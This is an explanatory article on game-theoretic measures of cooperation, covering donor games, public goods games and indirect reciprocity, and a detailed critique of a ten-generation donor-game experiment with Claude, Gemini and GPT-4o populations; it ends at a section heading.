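# Measuring cooperation in populations of language models with repeated donor games and public goods games

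## The donor game, the public goods game and the theory of reciprocity

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by not helping, yet all do better if all help. Neighbours who share a well face one when each gains by leaving the cleaning to the others. Economists and evolutionary biologists have long studied these dilemmas with small games that have fixed payoffs. In the 2020s researchers began to run the same games with large language models, the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually have a group of players, often copies of a single model, play many rounds, and measure how much the players give to one another.

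In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain that they studied cooperation because models acting for different people will interact with each other, and safety tests at the time mostly covered single exchanges between one model and one human.

### The two games

In the donor game, the experimenter pairs players at random and makes one of each pair the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can either pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or do nothing. For example, with b = 2 and c = 1, Ann (the donor) and Ben (the recipient) might each start with 10 units. If Ann helps, she drops to 9 and Ben rises to 12, raising their total from 20 to 21. If she refuses, both stay at 10. Ann is therefore one unit better off in that round if she refuses, regardless of who Ben is or what he has done.

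If every player takes one turn as donor and one as recipient, everyone ends with 11 when all help and 10 when all refuse. A lone refuser among helpers ends with 12, and a lone helper among refusers ends with 9.

Some experimenters let the donor choose how much to give. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so each unit given is a donor game with b = 2 and c = 1.

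The public goods game has no donors or recipients. Each of N players starts with an endowment e and pays some part of it, cᵢ, into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor α and shares the result equally, whoever paid. Player i ends the round with

(e − cᵢ) + α·Σcⱼ/N, where 1 < α < N

and Σcⱼ is the total that all players paid in. (Here cᵢ is an amount the player chooses, whereas the c of the donor game is a fixed price.) The two limits on α create the dilemma. One unit paid in brings the payer back only α/N, which is less than one, but it brings the group α, which is more than one.

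Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four with an endowment of 20 tokens each. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, which makes α = 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 80 becomes 128 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pool of 60 becomes 96 and each share is 24. The three contributors end with 24, while the free rider has 44 because he also keeps his original 20.

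### How a language model takes part

A language model plays only through text. The experimenters write an ordinary program that pairs the players, tracks their balances and, before each decision, assembles a prompt, the text to which the model responds. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) publish their full prompt in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, and it is fairly typical. It begins with the goal (the player is a "self-interested, far-sighted, rational agent"), the rules, the payoffs and the length of the game. It then gives the player's name, the partner's name, what each of them holds, and a record of earlier rounds. It ends with the format for the answer, a short data record with one field for a justification and another for the move, either "cooperate" or "defect". The program reads the move from its field, updates the balances, adds the outcome to the history and builds the next prompt.

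In this set-up the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. A player's memory is only the text that the program pastes into the prompt, and ten players can be the same model called with ten different names and histories. Experimenters can therefore control what each player knows in a way that nobody can with human subjects. Every line of the prompt is also part of the experiment, including the line about the goal. A model told to maximise its own payoff is playing under different conditions from a model told nothing about its aims, even if b and c are the same.

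### Direct and indirect reciprocity

A player who cares only about its own payoff may still help others if help comes back. Under direct reciprocity, it comes back from the person who was helped. Ann helps Ben because Ben may repay her. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of helping first and then copying the partner's last move, works this way. It requires the same two players to keep meeting. Under indirect reciprocity, the help comes back from someone else. Ann helps Ben, Carla sees or hears about it, and Carla later helps Ann. Strangers can sustain this as long as information about past conduct spreads.

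Direct and indirect reciprocity are easy to confuse in data, since a player who helps often will tend to receive more help under either. Experimenters who want to study indirect reciprocity therefore arrange the pairings so that no two players meet twice. Vallinder and Hughes do this, as do Zhu and colleagues.

### Image scoring and its weak point

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built the model that most later work starts from. Every player has an image score, a public number that begins at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a threshold k, and the player helps any recipient whose score is at least k. Players with a very low k help everybody, and those with a very high k help nobody. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone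 who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with random thresholds k. They drew 125 donor-recipient pairs in each generation, set b = 1 and c = 0.1, and gave each player offspring in proportion to its payoff. After 150 generations, almost all players used k = 0, although players took part in an average of only 2.5 meetings in a lifetime.

A simpler version of the model yields an exact condition. Let the score be just good or bad, according to the player's last act as donor, and let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score. Donors who know it help only the good; donors who do not know it help anyway. Suppose everybody else plays like this. Helping costs a player c now, and the good score it buys lasts until that player's next turn as donor. In a long game with roles drawn at random, a player is a recipient once, on average,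 between two turns as donor. On that occasion a bad score would forfeit b if the donor knew of it, which happens with probability q. So helping pays when

qb > c.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the probability q that a donor knows the recipient's score must be greater than one half. The game must also last long enough for donors to get back more than they gave up to earn a good score. Nowak and Sigmund put the minimum average number of rounds at (qb + c)/(qb − c), which for the same b and c is three if everyone knows every score and five if q is three quarters.

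Players know less about each other as groups grow. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each meeting, the strategies with k of 0 or less made up 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100.

All this assumes that enough others already follow the rule. To find how many are needed, Nowak and Sigmund modelled a population of discriminators, who follow the rule, and defectors, who never help. They used replicator dynamics, in which types that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. Discriminators take over only if their starting share is above a threshold. For b = 2, c = 1, fully public scores and an average of ten rounds, the threshold is about 61 per cent by Nowak and Sigmund's formula.

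Image scoring breaks down below the same threshold. A second-order free rider helps but leaves punishment to others, which in this game means helping everyone, including players with bad scores. In a population without defectors, such a player earns exactly what a discriminator earns, so its share changes only by chance. Once drift has taken the discriminators below 61 per cent, a defector who appears will prosper. Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations with occasional mutation never reached a stable state. Discriminators displaced defectors, indiscriminate helpers spread among the discriminators, and defectors came back.

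Image scoring also gives the individual donor no incentive to refuse a low scorer, because refusing lowers her own score, as Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues point out in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023). Mistakes make matters worse. If Ann once fails to help by accident, Ben must refuse her and lower his own score, and then somebody must refuse Ben. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when players make errors.

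### Norms that allow justified punishment

Panchanathan and Boyd's remedy was standing, a rule under which a player who refuses someone in bad repute keeps a good name. Ohtsuki and Iwasa then looked for every rule that would do the job. They considered norms in which reputations are good or bad, everybody agrees on them, and a donor's new reputation may depend on the act, on the recipient's reputation and on the donor's own previous one. That leaves eight situations to judge and four in which to choose a move, hence 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 possible norms. Eight of them, since known as the leading eight, keep a population at nearly full cooperation and resist invasion by any rare alternative. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list them side by side. Condensed, they look like this:

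| Donor | Recipient | Donor's move under the norm | Donor's reputation after helping | Donor's reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Good in four norms, bad in four | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Help in two norms, refuse in six | Good in four norms, bad in four | Good in four norms, bad in four |

The second row solves the problem of second-order free riders. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good and keeps c, so punishing is now better for the donor than helping. An indiscriminate helper gives up c in the same situation and gains nothing extra, and under four of the norms, including stern judging, even becomes bad. As long as errors produce an occasional bad player, second-order free riders therefore earn less than players who punish and can no longer invade by drift. The third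 row lets a bad player become good again by helping someone good, so one mistake does not set off an endless chain of refusals.

The result depends heavily on players agreeing about who is good and who is bad. If Ann thinks Carla is good and Ben thinks she is bad, they will also disagree about whether Dan was right to refuse Carla, so one disagreement leads to another. Schmid and colleagues describe earlier work in which the leading eight could fail once players judged privately and sometimes misperceived actions. In their simulations, they replaced the two labels with a finer numerical score, so that a single misjudged act seldom turned a good player into a bad one. Four of the eight norms then kept cooperation well above 75 per cent when observers misread one act in ten.

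Whether people reason this way is less certain than the mathematics. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one, participants treated people who had refused to help a defector no better when they could see whom those people had refused. In others, participants made allowances for justified refusals but ignored the recipient's reputation when the donor had helped. In Tateishi and Imada's own study, 604 Japanese participants rated donors in written scenarios, and they rated a refusal more harshly when the recipient was good than when the recipient was bad. The experiments agree that people care whether a potential recipient has helped before.

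### What a known last round does

Suppose the players know that round 12 is the last. A selfish donor in round 12 refuses, because a good record can no longer bring any benefit. Everyone can foresee this, so a good record made in round 11 brings no help in round 12, and the donor in round 11 refuses as well. The same reasoning applies to round 10 and to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Zhu and colleagues use it to prove that when the number of rounds is finite and known, universal refusal is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the only set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point in the game. Public records do not change this result, because the argument holds even when every player knows what the others have done.

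The backward induction argument assumes that all players are selfish, can reason backwards, and know this about one another. A donor in round 11 who thinks that the donor in round 12 might reward a good record anyway has a reason to help. So when a language model gives in a game with an announced end, we cannot tell from the gift alone whether the model failed to work through the induction, puts some weight on the other player's payoff, or expects the others to be generous.

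### The endless game with public records

Experimenters can prevent the unravelling by describing the game as having no fixed end. Let the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, be the present value of one unit received next round. It can also be interpreted as the probability that another round takes place. Suppose that players alternate between donor and recipient each round, and that everyone sees every move. Suppose also that all players help until someone refuses, and never help again after that.

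A donor who helps, and goes on helping, pays c now, receives b one round later, pays c the round after that, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round, because all help has stopped. Helping is at least as good when the sum is not negative, which means when γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation requires γ of at least one half. At γ = 0.9, a donor deciding whether to help can expect about 4.2 units from continued helping and receiving. At γ = 0.4 she can expect about −0.24, so she should refuse. After a refusal nobody gains by helping, since no one will return the help, so the rule holds at every point of the game when γ is at least one half. The condition, γb ≥ c, has the same form as qb > c. In both, the donor gives up c for certain and must discount b, by q because the next donor may not know what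 she did, and by γ because the return comes later or not at all.

Stopping all help after one refusal is harsh, and it means a single mistake can end cooperation in the whole population. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the result with a rule that targets individuals, under which donors help only recipients who have never refused anyone. This rule again needs an exception for justified punishment. If turning away a known refuser counted as a refusal, a donor with a clean record would do better to help the refuser and keep that record, so the threat of punishment would not be credible.

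Zhu and colleagues also vary who learns of each move. If only the donor and the recipient see it, and the two never meet again, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to donate, even if the game never ends. If the recipient can broadcast a message about the donor, cooperation becomes possible under the same condition, γ ≥ c/b, as long as recipients report truthfully.

Universal refusal remains an equilibrium in all these cases, however patient the players are, because a lone helper loses c and gets nothing in return. Above γ = c/b there are therefore at least two stable outcomes, full cooperation and no cooperation. Theory does not predict which one a particular population will reach, so for language models this has to be found by experiment. The evolutionary model also has two stable outcomes, with a threshold of 61 per cent separating populations that end in cooperation from those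 that end in defection.

### What people do in the laboratory

Human players fit neither extreme, as their contributions in public goods games start fairly high and then decline. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments without punishment in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 per cent of the endowment, but in the final period 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but a little less than the others.

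Punishment usually reverses the trend. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 112 students played ten periods with punishment and ten without, in either order, and knew how many periods each condition had. In the punishment condition, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend money to cut another player's earnings by 10 per cent per punishment point. In the example above, if each of the three contributors assigned the free rider three points at a cost of 4 tokens, the free rider would fall from 44 tokens to 4.4 and the contributors from 24 to 20. In groups that stayed together, average contributions in the final period were 18.2 tokens out of 20 with punishment and 3.2 without. In groups reshuffled every period, they were 12.3 and 1.9. Backward induction predicts that selfish players would contribute nothing in either condition, because none of them would spend tokens on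 punishment. The effect depends on who punishes whom. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran a standard public goods game in Southern Europe, where free riders often punish contributors, and found that such punishment reduced cooperation.

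## A donor game played over ten generations of language models

In December 2024 Vallinder and Hughes tested whether a population of language models would develop indirect reciprocity without being told to. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three companies have since replaced these models, so the results below are for 2024 systems. Later experimenters still compare their work with this design.

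The design comes from the study of cultural evolution, which is how the things people learn from one another, such as customs and skills, change over time. People copy those who do well, though imperfectly, and some habits spread while others die out. Vallinder and Hughes built a small version of this process out of donor games. They see it as a simplified picture of how AI agents will spread in practice, with users dropping assistants that do badly and companies rewriting the prompts of those that lag behind.

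### Twelve agents, twelve rounds, ten generations

Each population has 12 agents, all running on the same model, and each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the program pairs the agents. The donor gives up any amount it chooses, the recipient gets twice that, and the roles alternate from round to round. The agents are not told that the game lasts 12 rounds, so they cannot reason backwards from a known end. Vallinder and Hughes say that no two agents meet twice, but this cannot be strictly true, because each agent has only 11 possible partners for 12 rounds.

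After the game, the six richest agents survive and keep their strategies. Six newcomers replace the rest and read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Everyone then starts again from 10 units, and the cycle continues for ten generations. The newcomers' strategies differ because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, which Vallinder and Hughes set to 0.8. They ran the experiment five times per model. Each run cost $10.21 for Claude, $6.90 for GPT-4o and $0.09 for Gemini, or about $86 for all fifteen runs.

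Each generation plays the game twice, because whoever receives in the last round has an unearned advantage. If every donor gives everything, half the agents hold 30 units after round 1 and half hold nothing. In round 2 the first half give away their 30 units and the others receive 60. The recipients' holdings double each round, so after round 12 the last recipients hold 61,440 units each and the last donors hold nothing, although they all behaved the same way. If every donor gives half of its balance, the last recipients end with about 577 units and the last donors with about 211. Vallinder and Hughes therefore wipe the balances and records and run a second game, in which the agents who donated last in the first game receive last, and vice versa. They pick the survivors by average score over the two games.

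By the same arithmetic, if everyone gives everything, the average agent ends with 30,720 units, the highest possible figure. If everyone gives 80 per cent each time, the average is about 5,400. It is 394 at 50 per cent and 37 at 20 per cent, and it stays at 10 if nobody gives.

### What an agent reads before it decides

The system prompt contains a few sentences of rules, the goal of holding as many units as possible after the final round, and a warning that only the best-performing half will survive and play on.

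New agents receive the strategy prompt at the start of a generation. First-generation agents have only the description of the game to work from. Agents that join in later generations see the survivors' strategies and final scores, followed by the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." Both versions of the prompt explain at length what a donor will know about a recipient. The agent thinks step by step and then writes its strategy in one sentence.

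That sentence returns in the donation prompt, which the program assembles afresh for every decision. Vallinder and Hughes print an example from round 4 of generation 3. The donor is agent 2_4, which holds 74 units. Its strategy is to begin with a moderate gift and then to give more to the generous and less to the untrustworthy, judging by the latest gifts of the recipient and the recipient's partner. The recipient, agent 1_3, holds 56 units and comes with this record:

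- In round 3, 1_3 gave 60 per cent of its resources to 1_2.
- In round 2, 1_2 gave 50 per cent to 1_10.
- In round 1, 1_10 gave 50 per cent to 1_11.

The agent reasons briefly about how its strategy applies, then names a number of units to give. Here the strategy favors a fairly large gift, since 1_3 gave more than half to a partner who had itself given half. Suppose 2_4 gives 37 units, half of what it holds, leaving it with 37 and bringing 1_3 to 130. In round 5, 2_4 receives, and its donor will read that 2_4 gave 50 per cent to 1_3, followed by the gifts from rounds 3 and 2. The gift from round 1 drops off because the record covers at most three rounds.

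So a donor sees only one of the recipient's own actions, and the rest of the record concerns other agents. Vallinder and Hughes chose this chain as the least information that would still allow a norm of justified punishment. If 1_3 had given nothing to 1_2, agent 2_4 could check how 1_2 had behaved one round earlier and decide whether 1_3 was free riding or punishing a free rider. Hughes compares such a norm to policing in an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*. Vallinder and Hughes also considered showing the full history, but in their informal trials the models could not make use of so much data.

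### Rising, flat and falling populations

Only Claude's populations became more cooperative over the generations, in three of five runs. Several Gemini runs rose for a few generations and then collapsed. All five GPT-4o runs declined from an already low level. In the short version that Vallinder and Hughes published in 2025, the charts of average final resources go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. By the arithmetic above, reaching those limits would require everyone to give roughly 80, 55 and 20 per cent of their balance each time, respectively.

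Vallinder and Hughes also tracked the average share that agents gave away in each model's best run. It rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and by 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. These figures make all three models look more cooperative than they typically were, because the best run is the one with the highest resources in generation 10.

First-generation giving was 44 and 47 per cent in the two Claude runs that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of initial cooperation, below which agents end up refusing to give to one another. That would fit the theory of image scoring, where discriminators take over only if enough of them are present at the start. But with five runs, the three successful ones would have the highest initial giving by chance one time in ten. The supplement charts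 ten more Claude runs but omits the first-generation donations that would test the idea.

### How the strategies changed

For each model, Vallinder and Hughes print the strategy of one randomly chosen agent from the first generation and one from the tenth. In condensed form:

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Give 40% first. Then give the average of the three gifts in the record, within 10–70%. | Give 62% first. Then give a weighted average of the three gifts (76% of the weight on the recipient's own, 19% and 5% on the earlier ones) plus 19 points, within 28–89%. If the recipient gave less than 24%, give 47% minus the shortfall, but at least 25%. Make small adjustments for time and chance. |
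| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Give a moderate amount first. Then adjust to the latest gifts of the recipient and its partner. | The same, with less weight on the partner and a "dynamic forgiveness factor". |
| GPT-4o | Give 20% first. Then give 10 points more if the recipient gave over 50% and 10 points less if it gave under 50%, but at least 10%. | Give 6% first. Then give 7 points more if anyone in the record gave over 50% and 4 points less if anyone gave under 25%, within 6–42%. |

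If all twelve agents followed GPT-4o's first rule, they would each give 20 per cent, meet recipients who had also given less than half, and drop to the floor of 10 per cent. If they all followed its later rule, gifts would start at 6 per cent and could never rise, because only a gift above 50 per cent earns an increase and no agent may give more than 42. Claude's first rule would hold all twelve at 40 per cent for the whole game. Its later rule adds 19 points to the recorded percentage, so gifts would reach the cap of 89 per cent by about the third round.

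At that level, an agent facing the later Claude rule also loses more by refusing to give than it saves. Suppose each agent holds 100 units when its turn to give comes. An agent that refuses saves 89 units, but in the next round its donor gives 25 units instead of 89. Donations are doubled, so the agent receives 50 units instead of 178, a loss of 128. The rule is still lenient, because the donor gives a quarter of its balance even to an agent that gave nothing.

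Small differences in the first generation may partly explain why runs of the same model ended so far apart. Another first-generation Claude agent, quoted in the supplement, wrote almost the same rule as the one in the table, but added 10 points to the average and allowed gifts of up to 100 per cent. In a population of its copies, gifts would rise steadily, while copies of the agent in the table would stay at 40.

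Vallinder and Hughes note that strategies became more complex over time, Claude's most of all. Some of the added complexity was useless. The tenth-generation Claude strategy in the table includes a bonus for the final 14 per cent of rounds, but the agent using it could not tell which rounds those were. Another Claude agent planned adjustments up to round 15 of a 12-round game. New agents were instructed to modify what they read, so extra clauses could accumulate whether or not they increased an agent's payoff.

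### Why Claude's populations gave more

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations. The first is that Claude agents may have started out more generous, and that agents responded to this generosity with generosity in later rounds. In the best runs, Claude did start out more generous than GPT-4o, but only slightly more generous than Gemini, whose populations did not keep their gains.

Another possibility is that Claude's strategies withheld enough from stingy agents that generous ones ended up richer and survived. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors had given more than the agents who dropped out, compared with only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak.

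The remaining explanation is mutation bias, a tendency of the model to rewrite inherited strategies in one direction whether or not the change earns agents more resources. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read in the Claude run, and often less generous in the GPT-4o run. If mutation bias is the main cause, giving would have risen among Claude agents even if survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes say a proper test would compare the strategies of new agents against a fixed background population, which they leave for later work.

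*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such an effect might be, though in a different task. Populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds, and new agents received rewritten copies of older agents' prompts. When wrong answers could bankrupt an agent, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In a neutral condition, where the program removed agents and chose parents at random, it still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The second rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was half the size of the first. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition, so their results can't show how much of Claude's increase in giving came from selection.

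### Adding punishment

In a variant of the game, a donor could also spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Vallinder and Hughes added two sentences to the prompt, one describing this option and one reminding the agent that others might punish it too. A donor who spends 10 units on punishment destroys 30 in total, but in human public goods games, punishment can make up for this loss by keeping contributions high.

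Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, and their average resources fell well below those in the original game. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65 per cent of encounters and ended slightly richer than before, but showed no sign of lasting cooperation. Claude agents punished in 0.06 per cent of encounters. Their average resources were higher than in the original game, and more of the five runs showed a substantial rise.

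Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can use costly punishment to achieve higher scores, but its agents punished so rarely that this is hard to accept as it stands. Twelve agents form six pairs per round, which makes 1,440 encounters in a run if both games of each generation count, and 7,200 in five runs. The Claude agents punished in 0.06 per cent of these, or about four times in all. So few punishments can hardly have changed the agents' behaviour directly. The threat may have been enough, since an effective threat seldom has to be carried out, or the extra sentences may have changed how the agents thought about the game. The five runs with punishment may also have been luckier than the first five, since Claude's runs varied so much without punishment.

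### Changing the multiplier and the record

Vallinder and Hughes repeated the game with gifts multiplied by 1.5 and by 3 instead of 2. As in the original game, Claude's cooperation rose over the generations, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's fell.

The length of the record mattered more. When donors could see only the recipient's own last gift, Claude's populations improved less and Gemini's small gains disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that agents may have used the longer record to tell justified refusals from selfish ones, as the leading eight norms require. Alternatively, the extra entries may just have given agents a better idea of how much others were giving, and so of how much to give.

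The evidence favours the second reading. Hughes says in the interview that in preliminary tests he ran with Vallinder, Claude seemed to treat an agent who had refused a free rider no better than a free rider. The tenth-generation Claude strategy in the table reverses the norm, because agents who follow it penalise a recipient for having had a stingy partner. For example, suppose the recipient gave its partner 30 per cent and the oldest gift in the record is 50 per cent. If the partner had given 80 per cent one round earlier, the rule prescribes a gift of about 60 per cent. If the partner had given nothing, the rule prescribes about 44 per cent, even though the recipient had some reason to hold back.

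### The limits Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge

Vallinder and Hughes themselves list several limits. Real AI agents do not come and go in neat generations, and real populations will mix different models, while each of theirs contained only one. The donor game may also be more common in one model's training text than in another's, and a model that does well in it may behave differently in other dilemmas. They also did not search widely for prompts that might suit each model better. They still take the results to refute the claim that language models are universally capable of evolving human-like cooperation, and GPT-4o's five declines support this for the prompts they used.

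In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Vallinder describes informal tests that bear on these limits. GPT-4o agents cooperated when he told them to, but milder hints, such as a reminder that others may repay cooperation, had surprisingly little effect. Giving every agent the same personality profile, chosen to favour cooperation, greatly raised GPT-4o's donations. But none of these changes made donations rise from one generation to the next.

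He also tried one mixed population, which started with four agents from each model and added two from each in every later generation. Its scores were slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone and declined slowly. Vallinder's explanation is that the GPT-4o agents did well at first by taking from the others, which then donated less in response.

### No rerun on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the ten-generation donor game on models from 2025 or 2026, although Vallinder and Hughes released their code. Hughes said in the interview that testing another model takes little more than changing an access key. CakeCrusher's hobbyist reimplementation, in *cultural_evolution*, contains charts from a single run and does not identify the model. Zhu and colleagues used newer models in a donor game with gossip, but without generations.

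Another experiment on societies of language models, in which agents draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust, was independently rerun by van Erven (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, who also tested newer models. In the rerun, models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) is the nearest later work on the evolution of cooperation. It tested GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Zúñiga Bolívar asked each model to write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate with each other. The strategies played each other as computer code, and Zúñiga Bolívar then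 simulated populations of 12 in which the more profitable attitudes spread until one had taken over. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one took over in 70 per cent of simulations for GPT-5.4 Mini under its best prompt, the highest figure for any of the four models.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this reverses OpenAI's last place in the donor game and suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its maker. The older models' results in the same set-up suggest a simpler explanation, that the two studies measured different things. With the plainest prompt, the cooperative attitude won 53 per cent of simulations for GPT-4o and 49 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so GPT-4o was not behind in this game to begin with. The prisoner's dilemma simulations measure how well a model's cooperative strategies do against aggressive ones that the same model wrote on request, whereas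 Vallinder and Hughes measured how much agents gave away when told to end up with as much as possible.

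## What the ten-generation experiment can and cannot show

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average resources that agents hold after the last round. They interpret the rise in Claude's average over ten generations as the evolution of cooperation. This interpretation assumes that average resources track how much agents give, that five runs are enough to tell a pattern from luck, and that the rise came more from selection than from the way the model rewrites strategies.

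### Final resources exaggerate differences in giving

Donors give a share of a growing balance, so the score compounds like interest. Suppose that all twelve agents always give the same fraction f. Let D(n) be the total that the six agents about to give hold after n rounds, and R(n) the total that the six about to receive hold. In the next round the givers keep (1 − f)·D(n), and the receivers end with R(n) + 2f·D(n). Then the roles swap, so

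D(n+1) = R(n) + 2f·D(n) and R(n+1) = (1 − f)·D(n).

From these two equations, the total for the whole group, T = D + R, follows the rule

T(n+2) = 2f·T(n+1) + (1 − f)·T(n),

starting from T(0) = 120 and T(1) = 120 + 60f. Vallinder and Hughes do not give this formula, but it reproduces their maximum of 30,720 units per agent. The table applies it to the donation rates they report for the first generation of the five Claude runs, and to two higher rates. The resources are calculations, not results of the experiment.

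| Share given each time | Average final resources | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 238 | 2.38 |
| 47% | 306 | 2.49 |
| 50% | 394 | 2.60 |
| 53% | 509 | 2.71 |
| 54% | 554 | 2.74 |
| 80% | 5,413 | 3.73 |
| 100% | 30,720 | 4.49 |

A population that gives 54 per cent ends up 2.3 times as rich as one that gives 44 per cent. From 44 per cent upward, each extra percentage point of giving adds roughly 9 per cent to final resources.

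The best Claude run, in which giving rose by 4.35 per cent per generation, shows how much this matters. The figure is probably relative growth, because adding 4.35 percentage points nine times to a start of 50 per cent would bring final resources to about 12,000, twice the top of the published chart. With relative growth from the same start, giving reaches 73 per cent in the tenth generation, a rise of less than half, while final resources rise more than sevenfold, from 394 to about 3,000.

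Compounding also distorts averages over several runs. Suppose that agents give 80 per cent in one run and 50 per cent in four others. Mean final resources are then 1,398 units, and the 80 per cent run supplies 77 per cent of the total. Converting that mean back into a donation rate gives about 65 per cent, although the average rate is 56 per cent. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to units gives 665, which corresponds to a donation rate of 56 per cent.

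So the better measure is the average share of their balance that agents give in each run, shown for every run. The logarithm of final resources is a useful second measure. The two can diverge because a gift from a balance of 5 units counts as much towards the average share as a gift from a balance of 5,000, whereas final resources depend mostly on what the rich agents do.

Compounding does not change the order of the models, but it exaggerates the distance between them.

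### Five runs cannot establish a threshold

In the first generation, agents gave at least 50 per cent in the three successful Claude runs and at most 47 per cent in the two failed ones. If first-generation giving were unrelated to success, the successful runs would still have the three highest figures one time in ten. No pattern in five runs with three successes could be less likely than that, so five runs are too few to rule out chance. With ten runs and six successes, an equally clean split would occur by chance one time in 210. Vallinder and Hughes also appear to have proposed the threshold after seeing the split, which further weakens the evidence.

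It is also unclear whether agents in the failed runs stopped cooperating or merely failed to become more generous. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society below the threshold is "doomed to mutual defection". But a population that kept giving 47 per cent for all ten generations would hold about 306 units per agent, which would also look like a flat line near zero on a chart that goes up to 6,000.

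Even if more runs confirmed that populations that start out generous end up generous, there would not necessarily be a threshold. New agents read the survivors' strategies, so a more generous starting population passes on more generous advice, which alone could produce a smooth relationship between initial and final generosity. A threshold implies a jump, where populations that start just below it diverge from those that start just above it.

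The first-generation average covers two whole games, so it reflects how agents respond to one another as well as how they start. To test for a threshold, an experimenter could write the first generation's strategies by hand so that populations start by donating 30, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 70 per cent of what they own, and run several populations from each level. The 61 per cent threshold from the theory of image scoring can't be used to predict where a jump should appear, because it refers to the share of players who follow the rule, not the share of their resources that they donate.

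The evidence for GPT-4o's decline is somewhat stronger. All five runs fell, which would happen one time in 32 if each run were equally likely to rise or fall.

### Each agent has only six possible partners

Because the roles alternate, the same six agents give in all the odd rounds, and the other six give in all the even rounds. Every pair needs one donor and one recipient, so it always contains one agent from each set. Each agent therefore has six possible partners for twelve rounds, and new partners run out after round 6 at the latest.

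Vallinder and Hughes may have had a weaker rule in mind, that no agent gives to the same recipient twice. Twelve rounds is the longest game this rule allows. Each agent in the first set can give once to each agent in the second during the six odd rounds, and the second set can do the same during the six even rounds. But then every pair meets twice with the roles reversed, which is what direct reciprocity needs. The released code would show which schedule the program followed.

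Whether repeat meetings between two agents matter depends on what the donor can see. The donation prompt contains no history of the donor's own dealings with the recipient. If the program sends each prompt on its own, without earlier exchanges, Ben cannot repay Ann in round 8 for her gift in round 1, because nothing in the prompt mentions it. The exception is when the same two agents meet in consecutive rounds, because the recipient's last gift then went to the present donor, and the record names that donor. A schedule that kept rematches at least three rounds apart would remove this exception.

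Repeat meetings can also affect the scores even if the agents remember nothing. Suppose that Ann gives Ben 10 units, which adds 20 to his balance, and that Ben always gives half of what he has. If his next gift goes to Ann, it is 10 units larger because of her gift, and she receives 20 extra units. If he gives to someone else first and then to Ann, she receives 10 extra units. So Ann recovers her gift, or more, because she has made one of her future donors richer. The agents cannot plan for this, since they do not know the schedule, but it changes who finishes in the top half. The effect would be weaker with more agents, and it would disappear if the amounts donors gave did not depend on their balance.

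### Six agents survive whatever the group earns

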